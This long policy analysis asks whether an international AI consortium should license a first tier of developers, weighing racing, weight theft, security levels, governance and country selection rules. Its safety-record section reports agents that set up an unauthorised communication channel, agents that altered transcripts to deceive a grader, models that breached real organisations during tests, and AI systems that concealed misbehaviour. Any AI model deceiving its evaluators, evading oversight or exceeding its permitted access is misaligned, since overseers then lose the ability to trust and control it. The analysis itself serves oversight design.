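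In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants raced in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but added to their risk of a setback. Participants often chose the unsafe option even when that risk could reach 90%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. But these patterns come from exploratory analysis, done after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. Every race had two players, so the experiment shows that two are enough for frequent risk-taking, but it did not test whether ten would take more risks. If the effect of falling behind is real, it might matter for licensees, because the rules would keep them behind the consortium.

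Competition can also improve safety. Forethought's 2024 note suggests that rivals might examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or make safer products if customers can tell the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition gives companies a reason to invest more in safety but reduces the profits that pay for it. The paper models companies that build on one provider's AI, so its findings apply more directly to the consortium's customers than to licensees that train their own models.

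The models give good reason to avoid rivalry without a common limit on pace. They apply less to three licensees whose training limit stays below the consortium's, because those licensees would gain less from moving fast. The consortium could reduce that gain further by sharing profits among the licensees, though each would still want to win customers before the others did.

### The theft argument

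Each licensee would hold the weights of a near-frontier model, giving thieves another target. If each site independently had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in any year, the chance of at least one theft that year across n sites would be 1 − 0.95^n.

| Sites with weights | Chance of a loss in one year | Chance in three years | Chance in one year with a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 5% |
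| 4 | 18.5% | 46% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 79% | 28% |

The 5% is an assumption, chosen to show how the risk grows with the number of sites. Nobody has enough experience of guarding such models against determined governments to estimate the true figure. The risks at different sites are also probably not independent, because developers buy chips, software and cloud services from many of the same companies. The last column assumes that 2 percentage points of each site's 5% come from a supplier whose failure would expose every site at once. This makes it less likely that at least one site loses its weights, but much more likely that they all do. Four independent sites would all lose their weights in the same year about once in 160,000 years, whereas the shared supplier alone would cause that once in 50 years.

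The security of each site can matter as much as the number of sites. Ten sites with a 2% yearly risk each have an 18.3% chance of at least one loss, almost the same as four sites with a 5% risk each. If one of the four has a 20% risk and the others stay at 5%, the chance rises to 31%. A consortium worried about theft should therefore consider the weakest applicant's security as well as the number of licences.

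Forethought questions the claim that one project is more secure. A single project might attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier, before its defences were ready. If it were very large, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Governments could help private companies secure their sites, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states without such help.

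These replies work less well for a first tier. Dividing the work among several projects instead of one may remove the most attractive target, but under a first tier the consortium would still hold the strongest model, and the licensees would be additional targets. However, a thief who robbed a licensee would get a weaker model than the consortium's. The added risk of theft is therefore a real drawback of licensing, but counting the models that could be stolen overstates it if the licensees' models are much less dangerous.

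### A lead gained through favour

The first licensees would gain revenue, staff and practical experience before anyone else could enter. A company with a three-year licence and two runs a year could complete six near-frontier runs before a later entrant started its first. If the consortium chose among several companies that all met its standard, those it picked would owe their lead partly to the consortium's preference.

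States with more influence over the consortium could use this discretion to favour their own companies. In MacAskill's Intelsat plan, most decisions need only a simple majority, and the United States has 52% of the votes. If licensing were one of these decisions, the American government could choose every licensee alone. In the single-company version of Bostrom's model, governments could favour the leading company with subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips and let it buy them.

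A defender of the first tier could answer that companies already have unequal resources, and that a transparent test of merit would reward the safest applicants instead of the best connected. That would reduce favouritism, but the winners would still have a head start over an applicant that narrowly missed a licence. The consortium could shorten the head start by fixing a date for later entry, though early licensees might use their position to lobby against it. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because some experience spreads when employees change jobs or companies publish research, and later entrants might avoid the first group's mistakes.

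### Four alternatives

These arguments don't settle whether licensing a first tier is better than the alternatives. The consortium could instead keep its monopoly, admit every qualified developer at once, found a rival public project, or give more people access to its finished models while still doing all the training. The comparison below assumes that nine developers would qualify in a general opening. The theft figures assume the same 5% risk for each site.

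| | First tier of three | Longer monopoly | General opening to nine | Second public project | Wider access only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Three outside developers | None outside | Nine outside developers | One large project | Mostly checks on use |
| Learning about outside developers | Some | None | More, with more at risk | Little about companies | Only how they use models |
| Check on the consortium | Partial | Internal safeguards only | Broader | Strongest, if the projects are equal | Weak |
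| Racing | Possible | Only with outsiders | Greater risk | Possible between two | Little in training |
| Yearly chance of theft | 18.5% | 5% | 40% | 10% | 5% if the consortium keeps the weights |
| Lead through favour | Large | Contractors may benefit | Small | Goes to founding states | Small if terms are equal |
| Reward for compliance | A few companies | Nothing new | All who qualify | Founding states | All who may buy access |

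Researchers at Forethought have come to different tentative conclusions about centralisation. MacAskill mildly favours an international project over regulated private companies, mainly because it could slow down when necessary. The 2024 note, which compares one Western project with several, concludes that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power. An important reason for this conclusion is the belief that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% would give much more weight to the extra time a monopoly could provide. Centralising Western development might also prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal model weights, so prolonging a monopoly that excluded China might not end the race.

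If the monopoly continued, the consortium could at least strengthen its internal checks. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, proposes a board with legal authority to block new training runs, a separate team to monitor risk, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could start. Forethought asks what would make a project follow such rules once it had enormous power. Rival developers would be harder to ignore than an internal board, but no existing AI project is similar enough to either design to show how much this matters.

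Licensing every qualified developer at once would avoid most of the favouritism. Whether it would be less safe than starting with a small group would depend on how many developers could afford to enter. If only three qualified, a cap would make almost no difference. If twenty did, inspectors might be unable to keep up. The consortium could find out which was more likely by inviting applications before deciding how many licences to grant. Forethought mentions a middle course, in which several projects could operate but would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI.

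A second public project would balance the consortium's power better than small licensees could, if the two were roughly equal. It might also be more secure than a private company. Belfield ranks private companies below both national and allied projects for legitimacy, security and safety, but ranks national projects last for avoiding rivalry, staying peaceful and resisting misuse. These are his own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on them. He also considers a project that American allies might build without the United States, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He doubts its credibility, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American protection. A rival project would also need computing clusters that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and two well-funded projects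 with opposing sponsors might race harder than three companies under a common limit.

The strongest alternative to a first tier is wider access to the consortium's models. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the main training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with many companies, which would fine-tune them and compete to sell access. If the consortium ran the models on its own computers, this would not create new places from which they could be stolen. Customers would get much of the benefit of competition, and companies would not need to race to train larger models. The main weakness is that the consortium could withdraw access or raise its prices at any time, since no rival would force it to keep selling. Customers would also learn little about how it trained its models, and would have no independent model to use if it made a serious mistake. Because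 wider access could provide most of the commercial benefits without a first tier, the case for a first tier depends on whether having independent developers is worth the added risks of theft and racing.

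## Judging applicants on security, safety record and governance

The size of those risks would depend on which developers receive the licences. The plans for a monopoly contain no criteria for choosing a first group, so they must come from work on today's AI companies. A consortium would want to know whether an applicant could protect its model weights from theft, whether it had trained and tested earlier models safely, and whether anyone could stop it from doing something dangerous.

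### Security

RAND, an American research organisation, produced the scale that later work on protecting weights builds on. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unreported software flaws, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a system at each level could probably keep out.

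| Level | Attackers it should keep out | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Restricted access, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
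| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of every earlier level. At SL5, a developer would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in use by customers. It would supervise everyone who entered the site, and would make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. Repairs would take longer because engineers could not plug in outside equipment to find a fault. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

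Later work suggests that developers are still some way off. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a preliminary draft of the rules for the top level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead a task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a company to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years to work and up to $1 billion.

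Under the draft, the weights would stay in sealed computing areas, each inside a single building, where only tested and approved code could run. A physical limit on the speed of the outgoing connection would slow a thief who had beaten every other defence. For example, if the weights took up two terabytes and the connection carried one megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days. The same limit would make it hard to spread a training run over several sites. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would prevent theft with few drawbacks, while others expected them to be useless against thieves and a serious obstacle to normal work.

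In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the task force said that no public source gives the companies' levels on this scale, and that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. These are informed guesses, but Anthropic's own security standard for its more dangerous models is also similar to SL3. The standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, corporate spies, insiders and broad state campaigns, but not states that use novel techniques. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies protect their most advanced unreleased models less well than those models' abilities require.

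A consortium could check an applicant's defences by hiring specialists to try to break in. At SL3, RAND recommends that a developer give an elite outside team substantial funding and access to its designs and code. Using the levels as a pass mark would be harder, because RAND offers them as guidance, not as a complete standard, and its experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels also do not correspond to probabilities, so a consortium could not tell whether an SL4 site had the 5% yearly risk assumed in the earlier theft calculation.

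The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also makes the developer's own chief security officer or site manager responsible for accrediting the site. That may be enough for a company protecting its own property, but a consortium would need to send its own inspector. The inspector might have to keep some tests secret so attackers couldn't prepare for them, but this would make it harder for applicants to contest a refusal.

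An applicant with well-guarded weights could still lose the methods used to produce them. RAND has extended its five security levels to cover algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. For the same reason, the consortium's own contractors would be awkward applicants.

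If the consortium demanded SL5 now, it would probably have no licensees, but if it accepted SL3, leading intelligence agencies could probably steal the models.

### Safety record

A developer's safety record includes what went wrong during its training runs and tests, how soon the developer noticed, whom it told and what it changed. The incidents of 2026 show how hard such a record is to interpret.

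Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and that hundreds of them took part over several days. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, adds that the agents altered transcripts of their own activity to deceive an automated grader.

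Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused some internal ones, but has since resumed the outside tests under stricter rules (Captain Compliance, *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*).

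Other developers may have similar problems. METR's *Updates* lists written testimony to the US Senate in September on industry-wide patterns in the risks from AI agents. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems.

Counting incidents would be a poor way to compare these companies. Cybersecurity testers sometimes remove the controls that normally stop a model from writing malicious software, to find out what it could do without them. A developer that never ran such tests might have fewer incidents, but it would know less about its models.

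A simple count would also favour companies that hide their failures. Suppose one applicant has had four serious incidents and reports them all, while another has had ten and reports three. The second would look safer despite having had more than twice as many. If licences went to the companies with the fewest reported incidents, every company that wanted a licence would have a reason to stop reporting. The consortium could weaken that incentive by treating concealment as worse than most incidents, but this would work only if the consortium had a good chance of discovering concealed incidents.

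A consortium would have to examine every applicant in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed all four companies over the same four weeks, which makes comparison fairer because none of them can choose a quiet month. However, the companies took part voluntarily, and a consortium would need the right to search an applicant's logs without asking permission.

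Even an honest record would soon go out of date, because outside developers could not add to it during the exclusive phase while the technology moved on. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a count in which the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases in 2026 was 49 days. At that pace, a developer would make about 22 releases in three years. A company might apply with new staff, different training methods and a record based on models that nobody used any more. Contractors to the consortium would have recent experience, which would give them an advantage over companies that had obeyed the ban and waited.

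The consortium could offset that advantage by giving all applicants the same practical test. METR has done something similar at two companies. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses. The consortium could repeat its test after a few months to see whether the applicant had fixed what the testers found. The results would reveal more about current practice than an old list of incidents would, but they might not show how the applicant's next model would behave. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood warns that it is very hard to ensure test results apply outside the test setting.

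A recent record with no serious incidents would also prove little. Suppose each training run independently has the same probability, p, of a serious incident. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 clean runs, this is about 14% per run. A developer that had a serious incident in one run out of seven, on average, would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without one.

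| Clean runs | Highest rate per run still allowed at 95% confidence | Time needed at two runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 14% | 10 years |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30 years |
| 299 | 1.0% | About 150 years |

At the one or two frontier runs a year that Belfield expects of each company, few applicants could show even 20 comparable runs.

Luck would also strongly affect which developers looked safe. A developer with a true incident rate of 5% per run has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without one. If ten such developers applied, on average three or four would have perfect records, and the consortium might mistake their luck for skill.

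The calculation also assumes that a developer notices every incident. If it noticed only half, the true rate could still be about 28% after 20 apparently clean runs. Missed incidents are a realistic concern, because METR warned in October that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

A safety record is more useful for rejecting applicants than for ranking them. The consortium has strong reason to refuse a company that concealed a serious incident, but the absence of incidents is only weak evidence of safety. How an applicant responded to its failures may be more informative than how many it had.

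### Governance

A developer may have good security and careful engineers and still make a dangerous decision if its owners want the profit. The consortium would need to know who controls the applicant, whether its board could stop a training run against the chief executive's wishes, how it treats staff who report dangers, and whether it can abandon its safety promises when they become expensive.

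Ownership and the board's formal powers are the easiest to check, because company charters and shareholder records set them out. Investors also matter for security. RAND's measures for SL4 include vetting investors and other people with influence, and giving the security team the authority to refuse compromises. But directors with the formal power to stop a profitable training run might hesitate to use it if the chief executive or the largest investor could dismiss them. An inspector could learn more from the minutes of board meetings, especially from cases where the directors delayed a run or a release despite the cost.

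Whistleblower protection is harder to assess. In a survey of Anthropic's governance, the Future of Life Institute (2025) defines a whistleblowing function as the structure, people, procedures and resources a company uses to receive, investigate and respond to reports. An inspector can verify all of these and still not know whether employees are afraid to use them.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its account, breaking rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, the rules that protect a company's legitimate secrets can also cover what a regulator needs to hear. A first-tier licence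 should therefore give employees an explicit right to speak to the consortium's inspectors.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead rely on "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and grade its own progress, according to a report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026).

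This episode is better evidence against relying on promises that one company makes alone than it is evidence that Anthropic would break its commitments as a licensee. Anthropic's new policy ties pausing to what competitors do, and a licence that imposed the same limits on everyone would remove much of that excuse. The consortium should give little weight to an applicant's published policy unless the applicant agrees to have it written into the licence.

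The voluntary White House Accord has a similar weakness. NPR reports that its signatories pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company could less easily abandon a legal duty to be audited, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315. But a national or state law would not give an international consortium a right to see the results, and the laws would probably differ widely among its members' countries. It would be simpler to make an audit a condition of every licence.

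### Evaluators inside the companies

An audit is useful only if the auditor has enough access and no reason to overlook what it finds. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for permanent evaluators inside AI companies, and on 15 October Anthropic announced a first version of this arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and some details of the models' design.

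METR can also say publicly what kinds of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This safeguard is important because a company could otherwise use a narrow exception to hide an embarrassing result. Anthropic compares the arrangement to governments stationing permanent examiners inside the largest banks. It gives less freedom to evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers, who carry out narrow reviews and need its permission to publish.

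OpenAI has kept more control over its evaluators. In November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's description of these limits draws on announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

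Both companies could tell a consortium that METR had assessed them, although METR might have seen far more at one than at the other. The consortium should therefore set the terms of access itself instead of accepting each applicant's audit. In October METR recommended that outside investigators ideally have comparable access to code and infrastructure to an employee studying similar questions.

METR's independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative objects to its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as part of a broader argument that the leading companies want a cartel. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that METR's staff include former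 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its published list of supporters does not mention Open Philanthropy, though the list is incomplete. METR acknowledges that companies have given it significant free use of their models, which it relies on for evaluations and research. Its policy is to disclose conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

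METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are more persuasive evidence of its independence than its funding rules. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. METR made these criticisms even though it needed Anthropic's cooperation. They don't rule out subtler bias, such as a shared belief about which dangers matter, and METR has access to Anthropic only as long as Anthropic invites it.

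Evaluators chosen for their experience will often have worked for the companies they assess, since few other people have the necessary knowledge. If the consortium banned anyone with such ties, it might be left with independent inspectors who could not understand what they saw. It could instead reduce the conflict of interest by assigning inspectors itself, rotating them between licensees and paying them from a fee charged to all licensees. Direct payment by the company being assessed would be a more obvious conflict than past employment. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

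The consortium, however, would be developing models alongside the licensees and might want to learn their methods or find a reason to exclude one. Inspectors would therefore need to be independent enough to publish their disagreements with the consortium as well as with licensees.

Independent auditors would also be of limited use without enough staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and that Anthropic's arrangement should count as a pilot. METR lists about two dozen technical staff, so placing six with each of three licensees would take up most of the team. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers.

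The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that evaluators with too little time may have to rely on weaker analysis. Mother Jones reports that three researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. It now has much better access, at least at Anthropic, but a consortium would rely on it, or on organisations like it, when deciding who may train dangerous models.

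Attackers could also steal developers' secrets through evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security tests at least once a year and monitoring for unauthorised access. A consortium should apply its security criteria to inspectors as well as applicants, because a spy who could enter every licensee's site as an inspector would be more dangerous than one employed by a single company.

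### A company or a national laboratory

A national laboratory would probably find it easier to reach the highest security levels because it may already have guarded buildings, staff with government clearance and help from intelligence agencies. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company could vet its staff well enough for SL5 without the government's involvement. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. The prototype government facility that IFP recommends would draw on defence and intelligence agencies and federally funded research centres. These proposals suggest how government could help, but they do not show that any national laboratory could protect a near-frontier model today. State ownership does not guarantee security either, since RAND cites severe breaches at several American intelligence agencies.

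The consortium would also have to worry about the laboratory's own government. RAND warns that organisations will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets on their own soil. A government that controlled a national laboratory could order the staff to hand over the weights, without having to break in. Companies face a similar danger, but a government might need a court order or new legislation to compel them, and an unwilling company might warn the consortium.

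A leading AI company will usually have more evidence of its safety record than a national laboratory, because it will have trained several frontier models and the laboratory may have trained none. Decades of careful work with nuclear materials might show that the laboratory's managers follow strict procedures, but would not show that they could control AI agents. If the laboratory did have AI incidents, secrecy laws might prevent it from reporting them. Its record could then look clean only because the incidents were not disclosed, as could happen with a company that disclosed nothing.

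A company and a national laboratory would also have different weaknesses in governance. A company's investors may press it to release models quickly. A national laboratory has no outside shareholders and can give up revenue more easily, but its government might want military advantage, which could be an even stronger motive to break the rules. Staff who worked on classified projects might also face prosecution for speaking to foreign inspectors.

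The last difficulty is that much of the laboratory's security would depend on keeping foreigners out, but an international consortium would need to send people from several countries to examine the laboratory's code, logs and models. A laboratory that refused them might be very secure against thieves but impossible to supervise. Before the licence began, the home state would have to agree to let cleared inspectors from the consortium enter, interview staff and report what they found. If the state refused, the consortium should prefer a company that it could inspect, even if that company's security was slightly weaker.

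### Whether a strength can offset a failure

This preference lets a large advantage in one area outweigh a small one in another. Letting good results make up for an outright failure would be much riskier. Suppose the consortium scored each criterion out of ten and added the scores. An applicant with 9 for its safety record, 9 for governance and 2 for security would have 20 points, and one with 6 on every criterion would have 18. The first would win the licence even though its model weights would be easy to steal, and good governance could not recover them after a theft.

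RAND argues that spending more on protection against hackers does not make up for weak protection against break-ins or bribery, because a thief needs only one way in. The licence criteria also guard against different dangers, so the consortium should set a minimum for each and reject any applicant that misses one.

The consortium could treat an applicant with little evidence of safety differently from one with a poor record. A new national laboratory that has never trained a frontier model, for example, hasn't shown that it is unsafe. The consortium could let it begin with smaller training runs under close inspection, and raise the limit on their size as the evidence improved.

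If no applicant could reach SL5, the consortium might license one at SL4 but limit its runs to 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27. Thieves might still steal a model, but it would probably be less dangerous. Good governance would not reduce the damage from a theft in this way. A lower limit also would not help with an applicant whose owners or government could overrule the inspectors, because they could ignore the limit too.

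## Which countries' developers would go first

A developer could pass every test of its own conduct and still be subject to a government that could overrule the inspectors, so the consortium would have to judge home states as well as developers. If more applicants qualified than it wanted to license, it would also have to decide which countries' developers went first. Governments and researchers have already sorted countries for related purposes, and the consortium could draw four possible rules from their schemes.

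### Four rules and four applicants

- Under an alliance rule, developers from the closest political and military partners of the consortium's leading members would go first.
- Under a contribution rule, priority would go to developers whose home states had given the consortium the most money, chips or staff.
- Under a rule of readiness for inspection, it would go to developers whose home states had given inspectors the firmest legal right to enter sites, question staff and report what they found.
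- Under a regional balance rule, the consortium would start with the regions that had the least computing power of their own.

In this invented example, four applicants have all met the minimum standards for developers and differ only in their home country.

- A US company. The US government pays for more than half of the consortium. American inspectors can come and go freely, but US export rules could stop their foreign colleagues from using the company's models.
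- A French company. France is an American ally and owns a small stake in the consortium. French law lets inspectors of any nationality arrive unannounced.
- A Chinese company. China joined after the founders and owns a larger stake than France. Inspectors may visit only by appointment, with officials present.
- An Indian national laboratory. India has stayed outside the consortium but obeys its ban on frontier training. Inspectors may enter unannounced, but may not interview staff who also do defence work.

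| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | US company | French company | Indian laboratory | Chinese company |
| Contribution | US company | Chinese company | French company | Indian laboratory |
| Readiness for inspection | French company | Indian laboratory | US company | Chinese company |
| Regional balance | Indian laboratory | French company | Chinese company | US company |

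The regional order follows each region's estimated share of the world's AI computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. India has only part of the remaining 5%.

If the consortium had three licences to grant, it would reject the Chinese company under the alliance and inspection rules, the Indian laboratory under the contribution rule, and the US company under the regional balance rule. The French company would get a licence under every rule, though it ranks first under only one. Small changes in the assumptions would alter the order. If China left the consortium, its company would drop to last place under the contribution rule. If the United States exempted foreign inspectors from its export rules, the US company could rank above the Indian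 laboratory under the inspection rule.

A government could pass an inspection law within months, whereas alliances take years to build and a country cannot change its region. Newcomers could also meet a contribution rule, but mainly if they are rich. Readiness for inspection is therefore the most useful thing for excluded countries to work on, and it is the only one of the four criteria that directly affects whether the consortium could supervise a licensee. It would be sensible to require full inspection access from everyone and use the other rules only to choose among applicants that provide it. In the example, only the French company would qualify at first, and the US, China and India would each have to change something before their companies could.

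### Founders, members and countries in good standing

MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" has nine founding countries. Forethought explains that he chose the five English-speaking countries because they already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four because of their power over the chip supply. He concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

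France meets neither test, so it would have to join later. China would also have to join later, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, though Taiwan could apply afterwards. That is a large concession, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China might still decline to join.

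Later members would have little power over the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15%, for a total of 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. Even if China bought all of the 23% on sale to later members, it could not block a decision the nine founders agreed on. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes rejecting a would-be member and judging whether an outside country is in good standing. It does not include approving a training run outside the project, so the American majority could apparently decide that alone.

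In the example, India would be a non-member in good standing, so in principle it could ask permission for a large training run. However, the draft treaty lists the ability to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership but not of good standing. An Indian laboratory might therefore get permission to train a model but have no legal way to buy the chips. A consortium that wanted to license developers from non-member countries would have to include a right to buy chips in the licence.

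### Certifying jurisdictions

A consortium could also assess each country's regulatory system and leave that country to supervise its own developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or projects. The proposal borrows from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which checks how well governments oversee air safety. National regulators would deal with the companies, so states with leading developers would not have to reveal their secrets to international inspectors. Countries without enough expert staff could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

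Participating countries would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to sell that jurisdiction specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, each country should have to write these sanctions into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments usually have to agree before they can punish a violator together, but under this arrangement the sanctions would apply unless governments agreed to withhold them.

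Certification would formally hold the four applicants' home states to the same standard. China could qualify if its regulator met that standard, and India could qualify without being any country's ally. But certifying France would cover every French developer, however weak its security, and would not limit how many could train large models. A first tier would therefore need a separate judgement of each company, which could apply only if its home state was certified.

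National supervision is also least convincing for a national laboratory, because the regulator and the laboratory work for the same government. The proposal excludes AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so it would not cover the Indian laboratory's defence projects.

The trade sanctions would work better against small countries than against the United States, the largest supplier. If the organisation withdrew the American certificate, other members would have to stop importing a large range of American software and services, and the United States could stop selling them chips. Those members might therefore prefer to overlook an American violation. Trager and colleagues allow for starting with a small group of states, which would make agreement easier but weaken the threat further, because an excluded country would lose access to fewer markets.

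### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to operating a tiered system. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains the framework's terms. The caps on chip purchases are expressed in units of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

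| Tier | Countries | Chips allowed | Route for vetted companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies and chipmaking partners, including France, Japan and Taiwan | No cap | One authorisation to build data centres in first- and second-tier countries |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | 49,901 H100 equivalents per country until after 2027 | Up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 |
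| Third | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under US arms embargoes | Presumption of refusal | None |

Buyers in the second tier could also order up to 1,699 H100 equivalents without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the national cap. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and three-quarters in the first tier, and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

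The four applicants rank in the same order as under the alliance rule. The exceptions are a more useful model for licensing, because they let a company get more chips than its country's cap allowed. To qualify, a second-tier company had to meet strict security requirements, show that it was cutting its supply ties with China, and satisfy four US government departments. The rule also "strongly encouraged" it to get an assurance from its own government first. So the administration judged the company and its home state separately, as a consortium would have to. But no exception moved a second-tier company into the first tier.

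CSIS describes the aim as keeping second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10^26 FLOP. The chip cap alone could not have ensured this, because a country that pooled its entire quota could in theory have finished a training run of that size in about 23 days at full speed. The administration also relied on controls over where companies could train frontier models and send the weights.

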